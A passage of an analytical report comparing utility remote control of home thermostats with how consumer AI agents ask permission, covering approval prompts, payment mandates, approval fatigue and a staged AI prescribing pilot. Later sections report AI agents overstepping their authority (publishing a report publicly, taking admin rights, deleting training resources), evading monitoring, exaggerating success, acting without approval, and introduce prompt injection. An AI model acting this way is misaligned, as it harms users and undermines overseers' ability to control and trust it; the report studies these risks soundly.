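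People also give up control more readily when they think keeping it costs money. *Consumer perceptions of policies targeting consumer energy resources (CERs)* (Newton, John and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,406 homeowners in the Australian state of Victoria to choose between three arrangements: keeping full control of a device, choosing from a menu of times for it to run, or letting their power retailer decide when it ran as long as it delivered the result they wanted. It then told them that if most people wanted full control, the grid would need upgrades that raised everyone's bills, and asked again.

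| Share wanting full control | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Car charging | 44% | 20% |
| Heating and cooling | 61% | 31% |
| Water heating | 49% | 24% |

Newton and colleagues print the last two figures reversed, as 24% for heating and cooling and 31% for water heating, which appears to be a mistake. In their data, 44% of those who first wanted full control of their heating and cooling still wanted it afterwards, and 10% and 11% of the other two groups switched to wanting it. Weighting these figures by group size gives (0.61 × 44) + (0.32 × 10) + (0.07 × 11), or about 31%. The same calculation for water heating gives 24%. The corrected order is also more plausible, because people feel a cold room sooner than they notice a delay in heating a tank.

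The fall is large, but the explanation may have exaggerated it. It labelled full control as the option with the "biggest increase" in bills, as if each household's own choice determined what it paid. But a single household that keeps control barely affects the cost of the grid, so it could leave the sacrifice to others. Everyone saw the explanation, so no comparison group shows how many people would have changed their answer anyway. After the explanation, the menu was the most popular choice for all three devices. Many people seem willing to leave the timing to someone else once they have set the limits.

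### Whether it matters who is in control

A utility, a thermostat maker or a public body could run the same event. Nobody seems to have made people the same offer under different names to test whether they care who runs it, so the evidence is indirect.

Fell and colleagues cite a 2014 poll by the British consumer group Which? in which 40% of people distrusted energy suppliers, compared with 25% for mobile phone companies and 15% for water companies. They see an opportunity for trusted companies from other sectors. The idea is reasonable, but people who trust a water company mostly trust it to supply water, and it might lose that trust quickly if it started turning off their heating.

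In a newer but very small study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in Britain to design AI agents that would represent their preferences about home energy. They mostly liked the idea, but some doubted they could trust an agent from a company with its own interests, such as an energy supplier.

The best example from a public body is Peak Perks, a thermostat programme run by Ontario's electricity system operator. It pays households C$75 for joining and C$20 a year after that. It had 15,553 participants at its first event in July 2023 and 145,606 by September 2024, according to the *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025). Hydro One, a utility in the same province, enrolled fewer than one in 500 of the households it sent postcards to. But thermostat makers helped Peak Perks reach customers, so its growth may owe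 more to the payment and the marketing than to trust in a public body. A household that accepts an offer in its thermostat's app may not know which organisation it is trusting.

Trust may also depend on who supervises the controller. Among the attitudes Van Hummel and colleagues measured, respondents scored highest on confidence that laws and government could hold networks to account, and lowest on belief that the networks would listen to customers. Yet some respondents gave distrust of government as a reason not to join, so public ownership would not reassure everyone.

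### How many people stay

Half of the Americans in the 2018 study said they would accept remote control with no conditions, but real programmes seldom enrol more than about a tenth of customers. Saying yes in a survey takes no effort and carries no risk. Many people also never receive or notice an offer, so the difference does not measure how many change their minds.

Statements about staying are easier to check. Liddell and colleagues report that in Sacramento's thermostat programme, 6% of the standard participants who answered a survey said they were unlikely to stay, as did 4% of those on the special tariff. The utility recruited nobody new to the tariff in 2024 or 2025, so the drop in numbers shows how many people left. The group shrank from 657 to 606 in the first year (7.8%) and to 573 in the second (5.4%). These losses presumably include people who moved house, so the share who left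 was fairly close to the share who said they were unlikely to stay. The same check is not possible for the standard group, because its rapid growth hides the number who left.

Sacramento has always let customers override events, so its figures cannot show whether customers would still trust a programme after a lockout. The figures suggest that people rarely leave a programme with firm limits.

Drop-out across the United States looks much higher. In the Parks Associates survey, 13% of households were enrolled and 12% used to be, so nearly half of those that had ever joined were no longer taking part. But the departures built up over many years, and many happened only because a utility ended its programme. Utility Dive reports that 69% of participants with smart thermostats said events were barely noticeable or less unpleasant than they had expected. Among people who might join, 29% were uneasy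 about someone else controlling their thermostat.

A director at Resideo Grid Services, which runs such programmes and co-published the survey, said that worries about comfort fade once people experience events. That is probably true for many, but the people who disliked events most are the most likely to have left, and the 69% satisfaction figure would not reflect their answers. A better survey would include them. Mecum's *A Wish List For Residential Direct Load Control Customers* did so in 2001, surveying 600 current participants, past participants and people who had never joined.

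Baltimore is the only case with a count of customers who left after a disputed event. The 2,500 who left were about 0.7% of those enrolled, roughly the share that Sacramento's tariff group lost in an ordinary month. However, most of BGE's enrolled customers had not lost their air conditioning completely. If everyone who left came from the 70,000 who had, 3.6% of that group left. Another 1,300 customers stayed but changed their settings, most of them presumably to a lower level. They may still have relied on the programme for the credit but no longer trusted BGE to shut off their air conditioner.

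The Baltimore count also ends soon after the emergency, so it misses anyone who left the following spring. Neither Xcel in Colorado nor EnergyHub in Texas seems to have published a count of people who left, though Xcel reported how many joined in 2022. To show whether trust survived, a utility would need to publish monthly departures for a year before and after the event, separating people who moved house from people who chose to leave. It would also need to ask those who stayed why they stayed.

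### When distrust is reasonable

Stenner and colleagues also tested whether a short message could rebuild trust in the company. Before asking householders whether they would register, they showed a random group two sentences written for that purpose. Distrust put people off somewhat less if they had read the message. The researchers suggest that people use distrust as a rule of thumb when they have little else to go on.

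The result is useful to a marketing department but a little worrying, because the two-sentence message cannot have changed how the company would run its programme. The message helped people if their distrust was mistaken, but if the distrust was justified, the message drew them into a bargain they had been right to avoid. We can't determine which happened from an experiment that measures only willingness to register.

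Some distrust of utilities is justified. A utility that chooses the hours of control to suit the grid is not acting mainly in the household's interest, so the 29% of British bill-payers who doubted their supplier on this point had reason to. Californians who feared unlimited control of their thermostats in 2008 had read the draft rule correctly. A Texan who suspected that EnergyHub's contract allowed more events than its publicity suggested would have been right.

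Distrust can also do harm, because a household that refuses a good programme loses the payment and the utility has to find the electricity elsewhere. BIT expects people to become more comfortable with automation as it becomes familiar, and recommends more public communication from sources they trust. Such communication is sensible where people's fears are unfounded. Someone who believes that the utility will turn off their heating all night is better off knowing that the limit is four hours.

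Van Hummel and colleagues recommend giving customers a say in decisions, which could improve a programme if the utility acts on what it hears. But involvement can also create unearned trust. The 12 people who helped design their own energy agents mostly came to feel that the agents represented them well. When Fell later put the same questions to each person and their agent separately, the answers matched only some of the time. Fell warns that participation can become an "overtrust engine". A utility that held friendly meetings with its customers but kept a contract that did not limit its control would be relying on the same effect.

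Trust is therefore a poor target by itself. A utility would do better to make promises that customers can check, such as a limit on the length of events, and to pay them when it breaks one. Customers learn little from a reassuring message, because a dishonest company can send one as easily as an honest one. A promise to pay each customer $10 for every hour beyond the fourth tells them more, because it is cheap for a utility unless it intends to run longer events. The utility could also still exceed the limit in a real emergency. Under such a rule, BGE could still have controlled the devices of its 70,000 customers on 100% cycling for an average of 7.75 hours in 2011, at a cost of about $2.6 million.

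## Consumer AI agents: how they ask permission and how users respond

Companies that make consumer AI agents publish limits on what their software will do without asking, but most of these limits are harder for customers to check than a four-hour cap on thermostat events. A typical limit is that the agent will ask before it spends money. This protects the customer only if the agent recognises that it is about to spend money and the customer reads the question.

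OpenAI's ChatGPT Work carries out long tasks in a browser on OpenAI's computers. Google's Gemini Spark can use either the customer's own Chrome browser or a remote one. Both can shop, make bookings and fill in forms. Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs software, so most of its users are programmers, but the best published data on how people respond to approval requests comes from its use.

### Access and standing permission

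By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can instead let it check the address and ask only if the address seems unsafe, or let it open every site, which OpenAI advises against. If a site needs a password, the user types it into a form that hides it from the AI model. The browser then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its data. Someone who signs in to compare electricity plans therefore also gives the agent access to that account for later tasks during that time.

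For connected apps, such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission. ChatGPT can ask every time, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or do everything the app supports without asking. Customers can set the level in a menu or change it while answering a request, since some requests offer "Always allow" next to "Allow once". Much like Nest's set-up screen, these requests offer people a standing permission when they want to get on with a task. OpenAI limits the risk by not offering "Always allow" for actions that need extra safety review.

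When Gemini Spark works in the customer's own browser, it can reach every site the customer is signed in to, which is much broader access than ChatGPT's separate browser has. But Chrome asks for permission before it first connects to Spark, and, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark asks again before each task that involves browsing.

OpenAI and Google also let customers set up tasks that run later. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example of asking to be told when a package arrives, and Google suggests having Spark propose a new itinerary if a flight is late. These are standing permissions, like a household's agreement with its utility, though the tasks in these examples only provide information or make suggestions. A scheduled task that sent messages or changed files would need more care.

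### Approval before an important action

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask in the chat before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does something else that would be hard to reverse, even on a site it already has access to. OpenAI says that in the desktop app, ChatGPT also asks before sharing personal information.

Chrome's auto browse feature, which Spark can also use, starts by showing a plan for the customer to approve. It may then hand the browser over to the customer for certain steps. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists these as finalising payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. 9to5Google (2026) reported at launch that customers had to press the "buy" or "post" button themselves. Pressing the button takes about as much effort as approving a prompt in a chat, but the customer sees the shop's own page, with its price and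 delivery date, instead of the agent's summary.

Neither company guarantees that its agent will ask permission. Google writes that auto browse "aims to ask", and lists buying something without permission among the mistakes it could make. To know when to ask, the software has to recognise that a click will have serious consequences, and websites don't always label their buttons clearly. A utility's four-hour limit does not depend on such judgement.

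### Taking over and stopping

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of 30 agents, found that browser agents gave users little chance to intervene once a task had started, and that two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave users none. Only five of the 30 had a "watch mode" for overseeing critical actions as they happened. One was ChatGPT agent, which required the user to watch while it worked on certain sites. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, and its successor can keep working after the user closes their computer.

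Customers of ChatGPT Work and Gemini Spark can now take over the browser during a task. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* tested ChatGPT's version the day after it launched and found that takeover did not always work. On a Mac, the screen had sometimes frozen when the agent asked the reviewer to take over, though an iPhone worked better. One reviewer's experience with a new feature can't show how often takeovers fail, but a control that people need in a hurry should work on every device that can start a task.

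Stopping is more complicated than it looks, because a customer may want to stop an action, a task or the whole service.

| What the customer does | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Presses Stop in Chrome's side panel during a Spark task | Browsing in Chrome | The task, which may continue by other means |
| Presses Stop in Spark's text box | The task | Saved sign-ins |
| Turns Spark off | All tasks and schedules | Paused tasks and schedules, which resume if Spark is turned on again |
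| Lowers an app's permission in ChatGPT | Some actions without approval | The connection to the account |
| Disconnects the account in ChatGPT | Future access through that account | Possibly a separate link at the app's provider |

Spark's two Stop buttons are the controls most likely to confuse people. If a customer presses Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini looks for another way to continue, and may switch to the remote browser or abandon the task. That is useful if the customer only wants their browser back, but someone who presses Stop because the agent is ordering the wrong thing will expect it to stop ordering. Google explains the difference between the buttons on its help page, but few people will look there in an emergency.

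Google also warns that customers may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline. It calls active supervision the most important protection against risk, yet it sells Spark partly as a way to get work done in the background. Customers can reconcile the two by scheduling only tasks whose mistakes they could undo the next day. Google similarly advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

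### One purchase, from request to receipt

A spending limit protects customers better if something other than the agent enforces it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and has since passed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is designed to enforce limits this way. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes the example of a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the customer won't be present then, the purchase goes as follows.

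1. **Request.** The customer names the shoes and the price. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks it should buy.
2. **Approval.** A separate screen shows the conditions, and the customer confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check. AP2 requires ordinary fixed code to run this screen, so that a language model cannot alter what the customer sees.
3. **Open mandates.** The approval creates two signed digital documents. The checkout mandate records what the agent may buy and on what conditions, and the payment mandate records the budget and the permitted ways to pay. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent cannot use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.
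4. **Cart.** The customer leaves. When the price falls to, say, $95, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs the final details.
5. **Closed mandates.** The agent signs a second pair of documents for this exact purchase.
6. **Checks.** The company that holds the customer's card details compares the payment with the limits and issues a token for it. The shop checks the cart against the customer's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
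7. **Receipts.** The shop and the processor each sign a receipt, whether they accept the purchase or reject it.

If the customer is present, there are no open mandates. AP2's *Flow Examples* has the customer look at the finished cart and approve that exact purchase. A shop that is unsure what an absent customer wants can also ask them to come back and do this.

A hash, which is a short code calculated from a document, links the mandates to the cart. If *C* is the cart the shop signed, the closed mandate contains *H(C)*. The shop completes a purchase *C′* only if

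H(C′) = H(C), and every condition kᵢ(C′) is true

One of the conditions here is that the price is below $100. If someone changes the price from $95 to $98 after the agent has signed, the purchase fails the first test but passes the second. If the agent signs for a pair at $120, the purchase passes the first test but fails the second. A confused agent therefore cannot exceed the price limit unless the companies checking the purchase also make a mistake. Once a shop and an agent have agreed to use AP2 under a related shopping standard, UCP, the shop must refuse any purchase without a mandate.

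A computer must be able to check the conditions. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but "close" is not unless the agent turns it into a list of seating blocks. The customer could then approve a list that doesn't match what they had in mind, and AP2 would still record their approval.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together provide evidence of what the customer approved and what each company saw. Such evidence would have helped in Texas in 2021, when the main evidence that a family had agreed to thermostat control was EnergyHub's description of its usual sign-up process. But AP2 lets the agent's maker sign with its own key on the customer's behalf. The document then proves only that the maker reported an approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the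 customer controls. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also does not specify how long companies must keep the documents or how a customer would obtain them.

### Whether people read what they approve

A person may sign an approval without reading the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention.

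Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but, as with a low override rate, the figure alone is not enough to establish that. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will also approve 97.

Users' settings are somewhat better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks already off.

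To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

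The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to calculate the share that both caught and the share that both missed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
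| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, adding human approval to auto mode's automated check would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, and 110 dangerous commands got past both checks.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop suggests that fatigue plays a part, although Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing of the commands at random, and people who got through more prompts may have been clicking faster all along. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because even early in a session about 83% of testers approved the command. Most of them seem not to have read closely, or not to have understood what they read.

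Programmers working on their own projects might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files to lose, and some may have assumed that a paid test could not do any damage. But people usually take more care when they know someone is assessing them. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode would become the default. Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often real users catch a dangerous command.

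Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that they read plans and have opinions about them, but not that they are good at spotting danger, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design. The difference favours the approach in Chrome's auto browse, which asks for approval of a whole plan at the start, provided that the agent then keeps to it.

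Showing fewer prompts is another way to make people read them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt once in every 125 actions on average. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can undo most things. An agent that books restaurants and sends messages would have to ask more often.

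There is very little evidence on ordinary consumers. PYMNTS's *Google Builds a Cart That Shops While You Sleep* cites a survey in which 48% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in having an agent buy their groceries or manage their subscriptions by itself, and 44% would let one buy gifts. The survey measured interest in delegating before respondents had to read any permission prompts. A company could easily adapt the experiment with testers for shoppers by putting the wrong date or quantity in a confirmation prompt, counting how many people noticed, and cancelling the order afterwards. Shoppers might well do better than the testers, because a wrong hotel date is easier to understand than a shell command.

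### Approving more, interrupting more

The best reply to worries about inattention is that experienced users supervise differently. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

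Anthropic concludes that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, an engineer called Kai says he runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when Claude comments on other people's code for him.

This account is plausible, but the figures support it less firmly than Anthropic suggests. They come from comparing people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The study was published five months after 19 September 2025 and covered only users who signed up after that date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool, or who had a bad experience after approving too much, would have dropped out long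 before then.

Interruption rates per turn are also hard to compare between the two styles. A user who approves each step can reject an action at the prompt, without interrupting. And turns may contain more actions when nobody has to approve them. If, hypothetically, a beginner's turn had 5 actions and an experienced user's had 15, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean 1 interruption per 100 actions for the beginner and 0.6 for the experienced user.

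Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Others interrupted because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). Preventing damage was not among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The interruptions are good evidence that experienced users monitor Claude's work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous action in time.

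Independent data show a similar pattern among active users. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In about 46% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected the result or reported a failure. Developers who let the agent write virtually all their code responded this way as often as the rest.

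Correcting the agent afterwards works well for problems that people can see but seems to work less well for hidden ones. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 when people had written it themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but equally frequent complaints did not bring the code up to the same standard. A correction may also come too late once a purchase has been made or a message sent.

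The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found in *SWE-chat* that it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's reasons for stopping include asking for test results (21%) and for missing passwords or access (12%), which a stricter count of clarifying questions might leave out. The developers in *SWE-chat* may also give unusually precise instructions. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of data, users should not count on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

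### When an agent does more than its user meant

Inattention would matter little if agents only ever tried to do what their users wanted. In August 2026 Anthropic described three occasions on which Claude Code, working for the company's own staff, had tried to go further:

- It failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account.
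- During a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand software containers and to delete resources that hundreds of chips were using to train AI models.

Auto mode stopped all three. In the first two, Claude was trying to do what the user had asked, but by a means the user had not authorised. Such mistakes are hard to catch with a permission prompt because each request looks like a step towards the user's goal. An employee who had just asked Claude to share a report might easily approve a request to upload it somewhere else.

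Microsoft drafted a rule for such cases in a code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026 and described by THE Journal in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under this rule, an agent that could not reach the internal drive and had no permission to publish elsewhere would report the failure and stop. The draft is not yet part of any model's training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it. The rule would also make agents less useful in the many cases where a second method is harmless, and users who want a finished job may prefer an agent that keeps trying.

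Anthropic chose the three incidents to show its safeguard working, so they don't indicate how common such behaviour is. It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and the systems may have flagged different kinds of session in each. The comparison is therefore better evidence that some serious mistakes get past manual approval than that auto mode more than halves them.

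Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. Exaggerated claims are a particular problem for people who supervise by checking the result, because such claims may persuade them not to check.

Agents sometimes act without showing a permission prompt. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes a 2025 case in which an agent from the coding service Replit issued several consequential commands during a delegated task without approval for each one. The registry classes this as "semi-autonomous" based on the authority the agent actually used, regardless of what the product's maker advertised. This rule is sensible for consumers too, because even an excellent confirmation prompt offers no protection in a session where the user has turned it off.

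Anthropic has moved to relying less on the user. On 14 August 2026 it made auto mode, in which a classifier screens actions instead of the user approving each one, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps. Many customers given this default will presumably keep it without deciding to, as most households in Sacramento kept the price plan they were given.

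The case for this default is strong for programmers, if Anthropic's figures are roughly right, but weaker for everyone else. The published data come only from Claude Code, and a classifier that recognises a destructive command may be worse at recognising a tactless email. The classifier also missed 12% of the harmful actions that the safety company Apollo Research tried to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the miss rate in normal use should be lower.

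### Permission that widens in stages

Claude Code's users give it more permission when they feel ready, or when they get tired of the prompts. A medical pilot in Utah instead expands an AI system's permission on a schedule fixed in advance. Since 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal repeats a clinician's earlier decision.

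| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit applies at every stage and probably improves safety more than the reviews do, because it rules out the most dangerous mistakes even when no physician is checking.

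The numbers of patients give a rough idea of how much the reviews can establish. If a physician finds no errors in *n* prescriptions, the highest error rate *p* that remains reasonably likely, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Finding no errors in 100 patients rules out an error rate above about 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out a rate above about 0.6%. These standards seem reasonable for acne cream, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200.

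The calculation assumes that the physician catches every error. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(nd). For a physician who caught half, the limit would be 6% after the first 100 patients. Physicians know much more about prescriptions than the paid testers knew about the commands they reviewed, and they have professional duties to the patient, so they should do far better than the testers' 13.6%. But they would be approving one sound decision after another, and attention tends to slip during such work. Utah could measure *d* directly by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue and withdrawing them before they reached a patient.

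For patients 101 to 500, the physician can still correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment. That risk is tolerable when the mistake is a cream that causes a rash, but it would not be for an irreversible action such as a bank transfer. A consumer agent could use the same three stages for purchases, with a low spending limit throughout. It would need to return to the first stage whenever its maker replaced the underlying model, because a clean record with the old model is weak evidence of what mistakes the new one will make.

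## Which lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not

Most published figures on how people supervise AI agents come from programmers, so anyone who wants to predict what other customers will do has to reason from something similar. Utility device control is a good candidate, and the argument for using it runs as follows:

1. A utility and an AI agent both act under a standing permission, for someone who is usually not watching.
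2. Both may also serve a second party.
3. In both cases, taking back control depends on noticing what has happened and making an effort.
4. Arrangements that share these features lead people to behave in similar ways.

If all four premises are true, we should expect people to accept an agent's default settings, rarely override the agent, and get angry when they discover what they agreed to or that they cannot stop it. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because two arrangements can share three features and still differ in another that matters more.

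Few households in the utility record override an event and most stay enrolled, which is reassuring. But many forget what they agreed to, and the safeguards work worst for people who never chose to join. A difference between thermostats and AI agents can therefore both weaken the reassurance and strengthen these warnings.

### Whether anyone is watching

The analogy with utility device control is weak for errands such as booking a table. Someone who asks an agent for a booking wants it and will probably check that it went through, whereas households don't ask for the events in which a utility adjusts their devices. Errands still make up much of what consumers use agents for. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in Britain, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most consumer AI had so far worked as a tool, with users still doing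 the coordinating and monitoring.

The analogy fits much better when an agent works in the background. The same research describes a hypothetical service that watches a customer's subscriptions, looks for cheaper insurance and broadband, and switches provider within limits the customer has set. That customer agrees once and may then hear nothing for months, like a household in a utility's device control programme between summers. Such services are getting closer. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) expects similar products there within months.

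### Who else the agent serves

A utility serves the grid as well as the household, and everyone involved knows it. It is harder to see whose interests an AI agent serves besides its user's, because that depends on how the company behind the agent makes money.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that merchants would pay it a fee on purchases that customers completed inside ChatGPT, and in January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements there. It promised that the fees would not influence its product results and that the advertisements would not influence its answers. Amazon's agent raises a different problem, because Amazon is also a retailer and competes with some of the sellers the agent deals with. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature sends a customer's payment and address details to other merchants so that the customer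 can buy from them without leaving Amazon.

These ties give companies a motive to steer customers, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Steering would be hard to detect because each customer might lose very little. Suppose an agent can choose between two equally good kettles, one at £40 from a shop that pays no commission and one at £42 from a shop that pays 6%. If it picks the more expensive kettle, the agent's maker gains about £2.50 and the customer loses £2, which few people would notice or complain about.

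The law already covers part of this. An agent provider that charges sellers for a listing, or favours its own goods, may break American antitrust and consumer protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that compare deals using an agent to disclose how they rank results, how much of the market they have searched and any links with suppliers.

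The warning about divided loyalty applies more strongly to agents than to utilities. A utility's interests differ from a household's on a few hot afternoons a year, so the household can guess when to expect a conflict. An agent's maker may have an interest in every purchase. A regulator could check whether commissions influence an agent's recommendations by requiring the company to run identical shopping requests with the commissions switched on and off, and comparing the results.

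### What people notice

Heat is easy to feel, but an unnecessarily expensive kettle is not, and a person may never learn that an agent passed their address to the wrong company. This matters a good deal for how to read override rates. Let *b* be the share of actions that people would reject if they understood them, *v* the share of those that they notice, and *a* the share of the noticed ones that they reverse. The override rate is then

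o = b × v × a

Suppose that 10% of the actions taken by a thermostat programme and 10% of those taken by a shopping agent are unwelcome, and that people reverse half of the unwelcome actions they notice. If they notice 90% of the unwelcome thermostat changes but only 10% of the unwelcome purchases, they will override 4.5% of all thermostat changes and 0.5% of all purchases. Judged by override rates alone, the agent would look much more acceptable than the thermostat programme, even though the same share of its actions is unwelcome.

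A low override rate was reasonable evidence that people were content only when somebody was home to feel the change. Many of an agent's actions have no effect that anyone would notice at the time, so the most reassuring figures in the utility record do not carry over. *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at spotting errors. The paper does not measure this risk, but it is consistent with the Claude Code study, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

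Some mistakes are easier to notice when an AI agent makes them than when a utility does. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, a parcel arrives and a charge appears on the bank statement, whereas a thermostat event leaves no trace once the house has cooled. Agents can also keep detailed logs of what they did and why. Customers are therefore likely to notice a wrong item, but unlikely to notice poor value or leaked data.

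Harm from agents is also likely to cause less public anger than the same total harm from device control, and so put less pressure on companies to change. In Baltimore some 70,000 customers lost their cooling on the same afternoon, and newspapers and regulators heard about it within hours. If an agent cost each of 70,000 customers £2 at different times of the year, none of them would have much to tell a reporter. The CMA and its fellow regulators have put up a form for people to report their experiences with agents, which may help, but again only those who noticed something can use it.

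### One small change, or almost anything

A thermostat event changes one temperature for a few hours. An agent might buy a sofa, cancel an insurance policy or write to someone's employer, all under the same permission. Unlike a thermostat event, it can also create obligations to other people, for example by committing the household to a contract. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the law firm Cripps, points out that most such tasks require the agent to accept a provider's terms, and that it may do so without asking the user.

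The lessons about informed consent apply even more strongly to AI agents. Baltimore's customers misjudged how long their air conditioning could be off, although that is simple to state in advance, and someone setting up an agent has far more to anticipate. The finding that default enrolment did little harm in Sacramento carries over much less well, because it depended on bills changing by only a few dollars a month. An agent with a payment card has no comparable limit on what it can cost its user unless someone sets one.

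Whether a mistake is reversible depends partly on the law. EU consumers generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase, and Britain has a similar rule, so a buyer can return the wrong shoes. The right does not cover hotel rooms or tickets for a particular date, and no law can undo the sending of a message. Two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, made much the same distinction in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (Humana, 2026) reports that they called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

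An agent's wider range of abilities is also an advantage. The Canadian utility's schedule did not adjust for guests or someone ill in bed, but an agent with access to a calendar could, and it could ask when it was unsure. Some of the overrides in the utility record happened because the device lacked information about the household, and a good agent should be overridden less often for that reason.

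### Instructions from strangers

Unlike a thermostat, an AI agent reads web pages and emails and may treat text in them as instructions. An attacker can exploit this by planting text that changes what the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

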